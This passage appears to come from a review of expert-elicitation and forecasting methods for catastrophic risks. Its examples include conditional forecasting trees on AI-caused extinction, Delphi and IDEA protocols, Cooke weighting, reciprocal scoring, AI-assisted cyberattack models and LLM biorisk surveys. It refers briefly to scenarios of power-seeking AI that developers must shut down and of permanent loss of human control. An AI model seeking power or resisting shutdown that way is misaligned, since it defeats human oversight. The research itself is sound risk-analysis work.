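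The interviewees were 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. In each interview, which took about an hour, the interviewer spent ten minutes explaining the trees and then asked for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Next, the interviewee brainstormed signs of growing danger, chose one that seemed at least 10% likely, and estimated the risk of extinction if it happened. Most interviews then moved on to a stronger sign at a later date, and then to a third. The dates were originally 2030, 2050 and 2070, but people who expected fast progress in AI needed earlier ones, so the interviewers began letting them choose.

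Few of these suggestions were precise enough to forecast, so the research team rewrote them as 75 questions with definite answers. One is whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives in some country by 2030. Keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election would count, as would restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. The team also adjusted thresholds that made an answer almost certain, because the answer would provide little information.

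Eight superforecasters then gave one-minute forecasts on all 75 questions, which helped the team choose a shorter list. The same people spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list. Finally, seven of them considered the sixteen scenarios formed by combining the possible answers to four of the best questions. Each forecaster estimated how likely each scenario was and how likely extinction would be in it. The published tree comes from these estimates.

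### Nine times as informative as what?

To test whether the interviews produced more informative questions, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of them with ten popular AI questions from public forecasting websites. They scored each question by its value of information, as a percentage of what a forecaster would gain by learning whether the extinction happens. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

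The comparison favours the interview questions in two ways. People on forecasting websites choose questions because they find them interesting, and nobody had selected the popular questions for what they reveal about extinction. The researchers had also picked most of the interview questions because they did well in a first round of quick ratings, some of which came from the same eight superforecasters who later scored the questions. They later added back two questions they had dropped in that round, one of which eventually scored highest. The nine-fold figure therefore doesn't compare a typical interview question with a typical question from a website.

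With so few people, one unusual answer can also dominate an average. The question about AI restricting people's lives had the highest average score of the 2030 questions, at 3.55%. One superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which means that half of the extinction risk they saw came from scenarios in which the event happens. Their score for the question was 25%, and without it the average would fall to about 0.5%. Three of the others wouldn't have changed their estimate, and one would have lowered it.

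Eleven experts, all concerned about AI, answered some of the same questions. The table shows the average factor by which a "yes" would multiply each person's estimate of the risk.

| "Yes" means that... | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems seriously restrict many people's lives (by 2030) | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and practical (by 2030) | 1.9 | 0.8 |
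| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that is seeking power (by 2050) | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Spending on AI is high and safety is badly neglected (by 2070) | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| No aligned AGI exists (by 2070) | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The experts started from an average risk of 17%, so their estimate had much less room to multiply than the superforecasters', which started from 0.25%. The direction of each group's change is therefore more informative than its size. The last question seems to show a dispute about alignment, because a "yes" would worry the experts and slightly reassure the superforecasters. But the answer would also be "yes" if nobody had built AGI, and the researchers suspect that the superforecasters were thinking of that case. The two groups may disagree about when AGI will arrive, or only about how to read the question.

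These results are tentative because only four to six experts answered each question, the researchers found them mainly through their funder and their own contacts, and no two questions had significantly different scores within either group. One clearer result is that the experts found the questions for 2050 and 2070 about nine times as informative as those for 2030 (p = .043). This fits the evidence from the adversarial collaboration that most of the disagreement is about what happens later.

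In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the experts considered extinction more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. This surprised one reader, since a frightening incident might make governments act. The experts could still be right, because an estimate conditional on a warning shot combines what the incident reveals about the world with what it causes. Evidence that the world is more dangerous can raise the estimate by more than the government response lowers it. A policymaker deciding how to respond to an incident needs to separate these effects, but the survey didn't ask anyone to do that.

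### Down one branch

The superforecasters' tree starts at a 0.94% risk of extinction. In the first event, a panel of experts concludes by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction are possible and will soon be practical to make at fairly low cost. The superforecasters gave this a 39% chance in the earlier survey. In the second event, AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and experts then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat.

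The chance that both happen is 2.82%, which implies roughly a 7% chance of the second event if the first has happened. The risk of extinction if both happen is 6.21%, or 6.6 times the starting figure. This branch therefore accounts for 0.18 percentage points (2.82% × 6.21%), nearly a fifth of the total risk. If neither event happens, the estimate falls by about half. The full tree has two more questions, one about AI restricting people's lives and one about power-seeking systems. The risk is 10.7 times the starting figure if all four answers are "yes" and 0.3 times if all four are "no".

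The researchers averaged the probabilities of the scenarios separately from the risks within them, so the tree doesn't describe what any of the seven forecasters believes. Its starting figure is nearly four times the 0.25% average from the main survey several months earlier. Five of the seven hadn't changed their overall estimate, but one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. The 4.2% estimate alone adds 0.6 percentage points to the group's average.

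Many of the forecasters had trouble giving consistent answers at first. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% can't also give an event a 30% chance and put the risk at 5% if it happens, because that branch alone would contribute 1.5%. The survey software caught such errors and prompted people to revise their answers. Consistent conditional forecasts can still be inaccurate, though, and the researchers acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people are good at making them.

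In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a series of ten questions from the study on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The series includes the question about extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and paired questions about the risk of extinction given each possible answer to an indicator. The Institute wanted to compare the site's users with the study's participants, but it doesn't appear to have published the comparison. The researchers had suspected that such complicated questions would be less fun to forecast and attract fewer people. The first indicators reach their deadline in 2030, and the series runs until July 2100.

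### Filling in someone else's tree

In both of the Institute's studies, people eventually answered questions from a common list. This makes the answers easy to compare, but it can hide structural disagreement, because people have to express their beliefs using events that somebody else chose. To address this, Molly Hickman, who worked on the conditional trees study, and Rajashree Agrawal suggested in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* (2025) that two people each build their own tree and then fill in the other's tree with their own probabilities.

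One can think of every question in a tree as a parameter, meaning an adjustable number in a model. Two people can disagree about a parameter's value, how much it affects the outcome, or how it relates to the others. They may also use different basic concepts. In one example, Arjun thinks about how competent institutions are in general, while Bernice thinks separately about how well a government would handle crisis A and crisis B. Asking about both crises seems almost redundant to him, but she needs both questions.

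The example has no numbers, so suppose that a catastrophe happens only if the government fails in both crises. Bernice gives each failure a 30% chance and treats them as independent, so she puts the chance of catastrophe at 9%. Arjun thinks there is a 30% chance that institutions are incompetent. He expects incompetent institutions to fail in each crisis 90% of the time and competent ones 4% of the time, so he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 24%.

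Arjun and Bernice both give governments a 30% chance of failing in each crisis, but his total is 24% and hers is 9%. They disagree about whether the two failures are connected. Her tree has no connection between them, while he believes that they have a common cause. The totals alone suggest that he is more pessimistic about governments, but when he enters his estimates in her tree, the result is her 9%. If Bernice added a connection, he would put the chance of a second failure at 82% once the first had happened, and the tree would give his 24%. If he had instead entered 49% for each failure, her original tree would have given his total, and they could have gone straight to arguing about the numbers.

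The test is harder to interpret with real people, because their direct estimates may be careless. Hickman and Agrawal describe an expert who starts at 10%, thinks through one related question, and finds that her answers imply 13%. For example, she might give the event a 40% chance and put the risk at 25% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. McCaslin's team treated inconsistencies as errors to correct, but Hickman and Agrawal treat them as a sign that the question made the expert think. When someone's numbers in another person's tree imply a different total from their direct estimate, it makes sense to ask which figure they would keep. If they keep their direct estimate, the tree is probably missing something they believe.

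Carlsmith's reviewers did half of this exercise when they filled in his structure with their own credences, but he didn't fill in theirs. Kokotajlo's estimate of the total risk was well above the product of his six credences, and a tree of his own might have shown where he thought the rest of the risk came from.

There is hardly any evidence so far that exchanging trees helps people find out why they disagree. Hickman and Agrawal ran a small trial at the Manifest conference in 2023. Half the room wrote questions that would inform a hard forecast, such as the share of married couples in 2050 who will be of the same sex. The other half judged the questions without knowing that a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, had written some of them. On average, they found the model's questions more informative than the human-written ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid conducting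 24 interviews, but the trial didn't test the effect of filling in each other's trees.

### Maps of the argument

A conditional tree needs events that either happen or don't. Much of the debate about AI risk concerns other kinds of claims, such as whether evolution is a good analogy for training. An argument map can include these because it needs no probabilities, only claims joined by arrows that show which ones support or depend on others.

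David Manheim (2021) introduced the best-known attempt to map the whole debate in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. The project extends an earlier diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes how the team reviewed the literature, consulted experts, and built a first version of the map in software that can accept probability estimates.

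The resulting map of possible disagreements can show that two people who argue about timelines actually disagree about a claim several arrows back, but only their probabilities could show how much that claim matters. When the project began, collecting those probabilities from experts was still mostly a plan. Without numbers, the map is also hard to check, because the most anyone can do is ask experts whether they recognise their own views in it. Explicit numbers are still unusual in this field. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values that go into them, and most existing work handles this by using narrative or describing several scenarios.

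Building such maps by hand takes weeks. Meyer's (2025) thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents a system meant to reduce that to minutes. It uses language models first to turn a text into a hierarchy of claims and causes, and then to add probabilities. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that feed into it. Meyer demonstrates the system on Carlsmith's argument, and describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary.

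Carlsmith's report is also unusually easy to use for this purpose, because he numbers his premises and states a credence for each. Even so, a network needs more numbers than he supplies. For instance, it needs the probability that alignment is much harder if there are *no* strong incentives to build APS systems, which he never states. Most authors give no probabilities, so a program has to make them up, much as Baum and colleagues chose numbers to represent the views of Bostrom and Goertzel. A reader could easily mistake these numbers for the author's beliefs.

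### Reasons extracted from a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, avoided that problem by extracting reasons without probabilities. They used episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews in which many prominent people have discussed AI. Two language models separately summarised each guest's views on AI and broke them down into conclusions and premises, including premises the guest seemed to assume without stating. A third model compared the two results and produced the final version.

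The models sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, one person couldn't hold both conclusions. The models looked for the premises that clashed in these pairs, and marked a clash as a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

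Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the danger is manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and one of Baum's co-authors, thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can add safeguards as they go and use good systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy compares lasting control to a perpetual motion machine, since it would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, and in the models their disagreement has three roots: whether progress will be slow enough for safety measures to keep up, whether people could recover from a failure, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies if they could not recover.

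The next table compares how common each type of premise was with how often it was a root of disagreement about existential risk. The figures for definitions are 100% minus the sum of the others.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

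Koçak and colleagues grouped the causal arguments on each side and concluded that the debate is mainly about design and emergence. Many optimists think AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, or see no credible route to superintelligence soon. Many pessimists expect goals and abilities to emerge that nobody intended or can control. This is close to the dispute between Carlsmith and Garfinkel over premise 3. The models produced the lists of arguments, but the researchers matched up the two sides by hand, so this summary is partly their interpretation.

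The study also provides evidence on whether people who worry about AI rely on longer arguments. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones had 5.47, a real but small difference.

To check the method, two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries and then reviewed what the models had found. In November 2025, at least one of them had reservations about 11 of the 109 arguments and thought the models had missed some. After the researchers updated the system, the students accepted 196 of 200 arguments from the same summaries without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary. But the students worked from summaries rather than transcripts, and they didn't check the later stage in which the models compared speakers and classified their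 disagreements, which the percentages in the table depend on. The paper reports how often the models agreed with one another at that stage, but they could have made the same mistakes.

The small share for values also needs careful interpretation, because nearly everyone on the podcast thinks extinction would be bad, so values had little chance to divide them on this topic. The method can detect value conflicts. In arguments about AI companions, value judgements made up a third of the clashes the models found, although that was not significantly more than their share of the premises.

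### Do the stated reasons set the numbers?

A count of premises also doesn't show how much each one affects a person's estimate. A single moral doubt can halve the estimate, and ten disputed claims about technology might have far less effect. Premise 6, which is partly a moral question, accounted for more than a quarter of the gap between Carlsmith and the Good Judgment panel.

Koçak and colleagues say they analyse expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. A podcast guest may choose the argument that is easiest to explain, or the one that answers the host's question. People may also think of some reasons only after making an estimate. In the conditional trees study, participants estimated the probability of extinction at the start of the interview, and many experts later said the exercise had made them think in new ways and produce ideas they wouldn't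 otherwise have had. Those ideas can't have been the source of their initial estimates. The two superforecasters who quadrupled their estimates between surveys may have done so because they had worked through the scenarios, although events in the intervening months could also explain the change.

Combining the two methods would give a better test. Researchers could extract a speaker's reasons from an interview, turn each into a conditional question, and put the questions to the same speaker. If LeCun is relaxed because he expects gradual progress, he should give a much higher risk when asked to assume a sudden jump. A small change wouldn't prove that the reason was insincere, since his other reasons might be enough to keep his estimate low. The researchers would therefore also have to ask what he would think if several of his reasons were all wrong.

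Even then, he would be predicting his own reaction, and people may be bad at that. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to their participants as the questions resolve, starting in 2030, to see whether their estimates have moved as much as they predicted.

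## Formal protocols for eliciting step probabilities

Engineers often need a probability for something that has rarely or never happened, such as a reactor's cooling system and all its backups failing at once. When there are too few records to estimate it, they ask experts, and the experts disagree. Since the 1950s, researchers have developed formal protocols for collecting these judgments. A protocol sets in advance which questions each expert answers, what they see of other experts' answers, and how an analyst combines the results. It can remove disagreements that come from misreading a question or deferring to the most senior person in the room, but it can't supply missing evidence.

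### One round of the IDEA protocol

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot study that used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). They ran the study for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and published the experts' estimates along with the reasons some of them wrote down.

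Their model of a cyberattack on a large company combines three quantities (how many criminal groups would try, how often, and how much damage a success would do) with three step probabilities. The pilot covered only one of these probabilities, the chance that a group creates working malicious software, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Professional forecasters had put this at 25% without AI. The experts estimated how far it would rise if the group could use a language model of a given ability. The organisers defined that ability by the hardest puzzle the model could solve, using five from a set of security puzzles called Cybench. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest of the five and five and a half hours for the hardest.

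The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes for each puzzle. They first *investigated* alone, with seven and a half minutes to read about the puzzle and enter a probability and a short reason in a spreadsheet. They then looked at their group's answers and *discussed* them with a moderator for five minutes. In the last two and a half minutes, each person *estimated* again. The organisers then *aggregated* the final estimates by averaging them. The table shows the estimates for the fourth puzzle and the averages calculated from them. Two other experts had left by the fourth puzzle.

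| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |
| Average | | 44% | 48% |

Discussion moved people's answers closer together within each group but further apart between the groups. The range within group A shrank from 20 points to 5, while the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. On the hardest puzzle, everyone in group A ended at 70% or 75%, and both members of group B ended at 38%. The overall average was 58%, about 12 points from the nearest final answer.

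Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. There were too few people to tell whether the groups differed because of their members or because of how the conversation went. But a single group might have settled on one of these views without showing that an equally qualified group could settle on the other.

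The discussion also seems to have cleared up a misreading by one expert, who lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. The organisers later discarded the answers of two more people who had misinterpreted the question. Experts also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle reliably or only once. People who agreed about AI could have given different numbers because they made different assumptions about any of these.

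Experts in the pilot gave single numbers, but in IDEA they often also give the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the truth lies between them. An analyst can then make the ranges comparable by rescaling them to the same confidence level. For example, if an expert's best guess is 30%, with a range of 20% to 50% and 60% confidence, the analyst can get an 80% range by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 17% to 57%.

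### Delphi and the pull towards agreement

IDEA is a modified version of Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, the experts never meet. They fill in a questionnaire, a coordinator sends back an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and they answer again, often for several rounds. In an early application, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end, but nobody could check whether the true number lay in the narrower range.

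Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but it also makes misunderstandings slower to fix. The IDEA protocol allows open discussion and usually stops after two rounds. Participants use the discussion to share evidence and settle what the question means, and they may still disagree afterward.

### Weighting experts by their test results

Averaging treats every expert as equally reliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a median guess and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

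If a perfectly calibrated expert gives a 90% range and a median guess for each of ten test questions, an average of 0.5 true answers will fall below the range, 4.5 between its lower end and the median, 4.5 between the median and its upper end, and 0.5 above the range.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the range | 1 | 3 |
| In the lower part | 4 | 2 |
| In the upper part | 5 | 3 |
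| Above the range | 0 | 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Share of the weight | 97% | 3% |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in each of the four parts, and p is the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The result is 1.5 for A and 10.6 for B. The analyst then looks up how often chance alone would produce a value that high, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score rewards narrow ranges, and in this invented example B's are about half as wide as A's. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, so B gains a little for being precise and loses far more for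 being wrong.

If A gives a disputed step 10% and B gives it 60%, a plain average is 35% and Cooke's method gives 12%. But if two of B's five misses had instead landed in the lower part of the range, B's calibration score would have been 0.31 and the combined estimate 31%. Ten questions are weak evidence for weights this uneven. Many studies also exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a minimum, and a minimum of 0.05 would exclude B at the original score.

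For a reactor, the test questions might be about how often pumps of a certain type have failed. Good test questions are much harder to devise for Carlsmith's fifth premise, about whether people would permanently lose control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts beat superforecasters on AI benchmarks, while superforecasters came closer on hydrogen prices and carbon removal. Someone choosing the test questions could therefore shift the weight towards either group and change the estimate of AI risk. Baum and colleagues avoided this difficulty by weighting Bostrom and Goertzel by judgement, but those weights are not based on any test.

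### Keeping the disagreement in the answer

In the late 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States reached very different results for many of the same sites. American regulators and the power industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. Its 1997 report attributed much of the difference to how the studies had collected and combined judgements. In one of them, a single expert's unusual view of how strongly the ground would shake had raised the average.

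Under the SSHAC guidelines, a study should represent the centre, body and range of the views that informed specialists would hold if they had all examined the evidence. The experts don't have to agree. The guidelines separate two roles to achieve this. A proponent argues for a particular model, while an evaluator considers every defensible model, including ones they dislike, and judges how much weight each deserves. The same person can fill both roles at different times but has to say which one they are filling. Independent reviewers observe the process and check the result.

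Suppose one defensible model implies a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of damaging shaking at a plant, and another implies 1 in 10,000. The evaluators give them weights of 30% and 70%, which produces a weighted average of 3.7 in 10,000. The study reports both models' estimates along with the average, so the plant's owner can see the tenfold disagreement and pay for research into which model is right.

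Carlsmith's reviewers acted only as proponents. Under SSHAC, Garfinkel and Kokotajlo would have argued about premise 3, and then each would have judged how a well-informed person who had heard both should divide their belief. They might have disagreed much less about this than about the premise itself. Deciding who counts as informed would be harder. Seismologists mostly share earthquake records and training, whereas people disagree about whether the relevant specialists on AI takeover are alignment researchers, machine-learning engineers or superforecasters.

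### Do protocols make estimates more accurate?

Delphi has a fairly good record against simpler methods. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat the average of people's separate answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures, so using some structure may matter more than which structure is used. For IDEA, Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Anca Hanea and others in which the discussion stage improved accuracy.

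The evidence for Cooke's weights is more disputed. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies and found that his weights outperformed equal weights in 32 of them, but this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. When they used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them, Cooke's weights did better in 26 studies. Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in a similar check of older studies in 2008. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the 26 wins, although the score used to judge the weights combines calibration and information, the same two qualities that determine each expert's weight.

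These tests all use questions with known answers. They give stronger support for using a protocol to estimate the damage from an attack than for using one on Carlsmith's later premises, where experts have no comparable cases to learn from. They also don't show whether people estimating a later step adjust enough for the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

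Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* that forecasters be rewarded for predicting one another's answers when nobody can check those answers in time. An organiser randomly divides people with excellent forecasting records into two teams. Each team predicts the other's median answer, so the organiser can score everyone within days, even on a question about the year 2100.

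Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to aim for the truth, its best guess at their answer is the most accurate answer it can find. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that teams could also score well by colluding, or by all making the same lazy guess. An organiser has to make these strategies impractical or unattractive, so that careful thought is the best way to win.

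The main evidence comes from an experiment in the 2021 paper, in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to scoring against actual outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people as well as scoring against actual outcomes does, at least on questions that resolve soon.

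Reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how closely they match another team's median forecast, doesn't protect against an error that everyone shares. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a median 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did. Suppose a forecaster had believed 30% but correctly expected the other team's median to be 2.3%. If the penalty were the squared distance from that median, the forecaster would have received a penalty of 0.077 for honestly reporting 30% and none for dishonestly reporting 2.3%. Scoring against the outcome would have given the honest answer the smaller penalty, 0.49 against 0.95, but only three years later.

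Karger and colleagues accept that such scores are imperfect proxies and propose trusting them only if they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict things people can check. One of their suggestions is to ask for both kinds of forecast on the same question and see later whether they diverge. This would catch shared errors about the next few years. It would be much less useful for checking the later steps of an AI pathway, because in the tournament there was almost no relationship between people's short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

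The random division also matters. If the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had tried to predict the concerned group's median, a good answer would have been about 20%. That answer would have shown that they understood the other side, but not what they believed themselves.

### Simulated experts in the cyber models

Later in 2025, SaferAI expanded from modeling one step to building nine complete models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general approach. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. The chance of success is calculated from the probability of each stage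 of the attack, given that the previous stage succeeded.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave 50 sets of answers, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Each set included a best guess, a range, a confidence level and a written reason. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds of estimates.

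The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, are capped at 100%. An expert whose estimate is far from the group average has a reason to be less certain, so Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from it. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. The low correlation might mean that the expert was overconfident, but an expert who disagreed with the group and knew they were right would also have one.

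To combine the answers, the researchers drew all the factors in each simulated total from the same expert. This kept a consistently pessimistic expert's answers together, unlike Bates's main simulation. To find which factors drove the extra risk from AI, they applied the log-share method to the estimates with and without AI, instead of to two analysts' estimates. No single factor contributed most across the nine models.

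For the other eight models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the panel, answering as five imaginary experts ("personas") with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the personas' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if all three quantities were 70% lower and the probabilities were identical, the total would be 37 times lower. In practice, the human experts' estimate of how much AI multiplies the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the personas'.

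The personas also agreed with one another more than the people did, which may only mean that one language model produces a narrower range of estimates than nine experts. In two of the nine risk models, the personas' answers implied that the AI of October 2025 would reduce the expected damage. The personas thought that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause. The estimates without AI had a long tail of very high values, which the personas often left out of their estimates with AI, lowering the average. A cybersecurity expert reviewed all the personas' estimates for plausibility, but the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The comparison suggests that simulated experts could help draft the probabilities in a chain, but they are a poor way to measure disagreement because their estimates vary less than those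 of human experts.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modeled an epidemic that one person or a very small group starts deliberately. The model's six parts are how many people have relevant training, how many of them have the ability, how many would try, whether anyone would stop them, whether an outbreak would spread, and how many people would die. Six subject experts, whom he chose partly for their differing views, and five superforecasters each gave ranges for every part.

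After estimating the probability of each step, participants saw the product of their estimates and gave an "all things considered" estimate, which could differ from it. Several moved away from the product, as critics of multiplying many steps would expect, but overall the estimates stayed fairly close to it. Participants then received a summary of everyone's answers and reasons and could revise their own answers.

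The median reviewer put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.1% a year without further AI progress, and Righetti's own estimate was 0.15%. Their agreement is weak confirmation, since the reviewers had read his reasoning before they answered. The reviewers still disagreed a lot with each other, and on some parts one person's 90% range didn't overlap with another's. The group's range also widened along the chain, from roughly a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

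Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, none of whom had seen anyone else's estimates. Participants forecast the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how this would change in thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. They didn't estimate a chain of steps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test about laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

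This offers a rough check on whether conditional forecasts predict how people will react. If they do, estimates made later in 2025 should have been near 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people after August 2025 about a very similar outcome, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. Most or all of these people were not in the earlier group, and some may not have known about the test result. Others may have decided, once AI had passed the test, that passing it meant less than they had thought.

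The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of an experiment, a rare case in which researchers measured something close to a disputed step. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from the summer of 2025. The table shows the share who completed all three main tasks.

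| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result corresponds to about five people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The trial's report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, estimates that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

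Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial result. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, although success with language models had been about five times rarer than they had predicted. They evidently thought that beginners' laboratory skill was only a small part of the total risk, which also includes accidents in professional laboratories. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some of the narrowing could be the same pull towards agreement as in Delphi.

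### How closely do experts and superforecasters agree?

The Forecasting Research Institute has described superforecasters and subject experts as fairly well aligned on near-term biological and cyber risks from AI. The medians support this for biology, where the two groups gave similar answers in the study by Williams and colleagues. Righetti also found much less disagreement between the groups than within them. There is less evidence on cyber risk, since superforecasters only led the discussion in SaferAI's ransomware study and didn't estimate its steps.

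Similar medians can hide a lot of disagreement. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of outbreak risk estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. People can also agree on the total risk and disagree about a step. Virologists had much higher expectations than superforecasters of how beginners would do in the laboratory, though the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. Yet the people who predicted the trial most accurately gave outbreak risks only slightly lower than everyone else's. Those who expected more from beginners must have been less worried about something else, or have thought that beginners contribute little to the risk.

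There are good reasons to expect more agreement here than on AI takeover. The forecasts reach only to 2028, and epidemics, laboratory accidents and attempted attacks have all happened before, so both groups can start from similar base rates. These scenarios also don't require an AI to have goals of its own. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides were much closer on the risk of people using AI to cause extinction than on the risk of an AI causing it intentionally.

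The results of the 2022 tournament fit this explanation. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities than biorisk experts to catastrophes and extinction from pathogens. The gap was smallest for catastrophes from natural pathogens, which have the most historical cases. The superforecasters' median for these was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%.

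## Nuclear war and nuclear winter: disputed steps with some data

History offers less evidence about nuclear war than about natural pandemics. Some steps towards a nuclear catastrophe have happened before, scientists can simulate others, and nothing like the last one has ever happened. A full pathway looks like this:

1. A crisis or a false alarm brings nuclear-armed states close to war.
2. One of them uses a nuclear weapon.
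3. The war grows into a large exchange.
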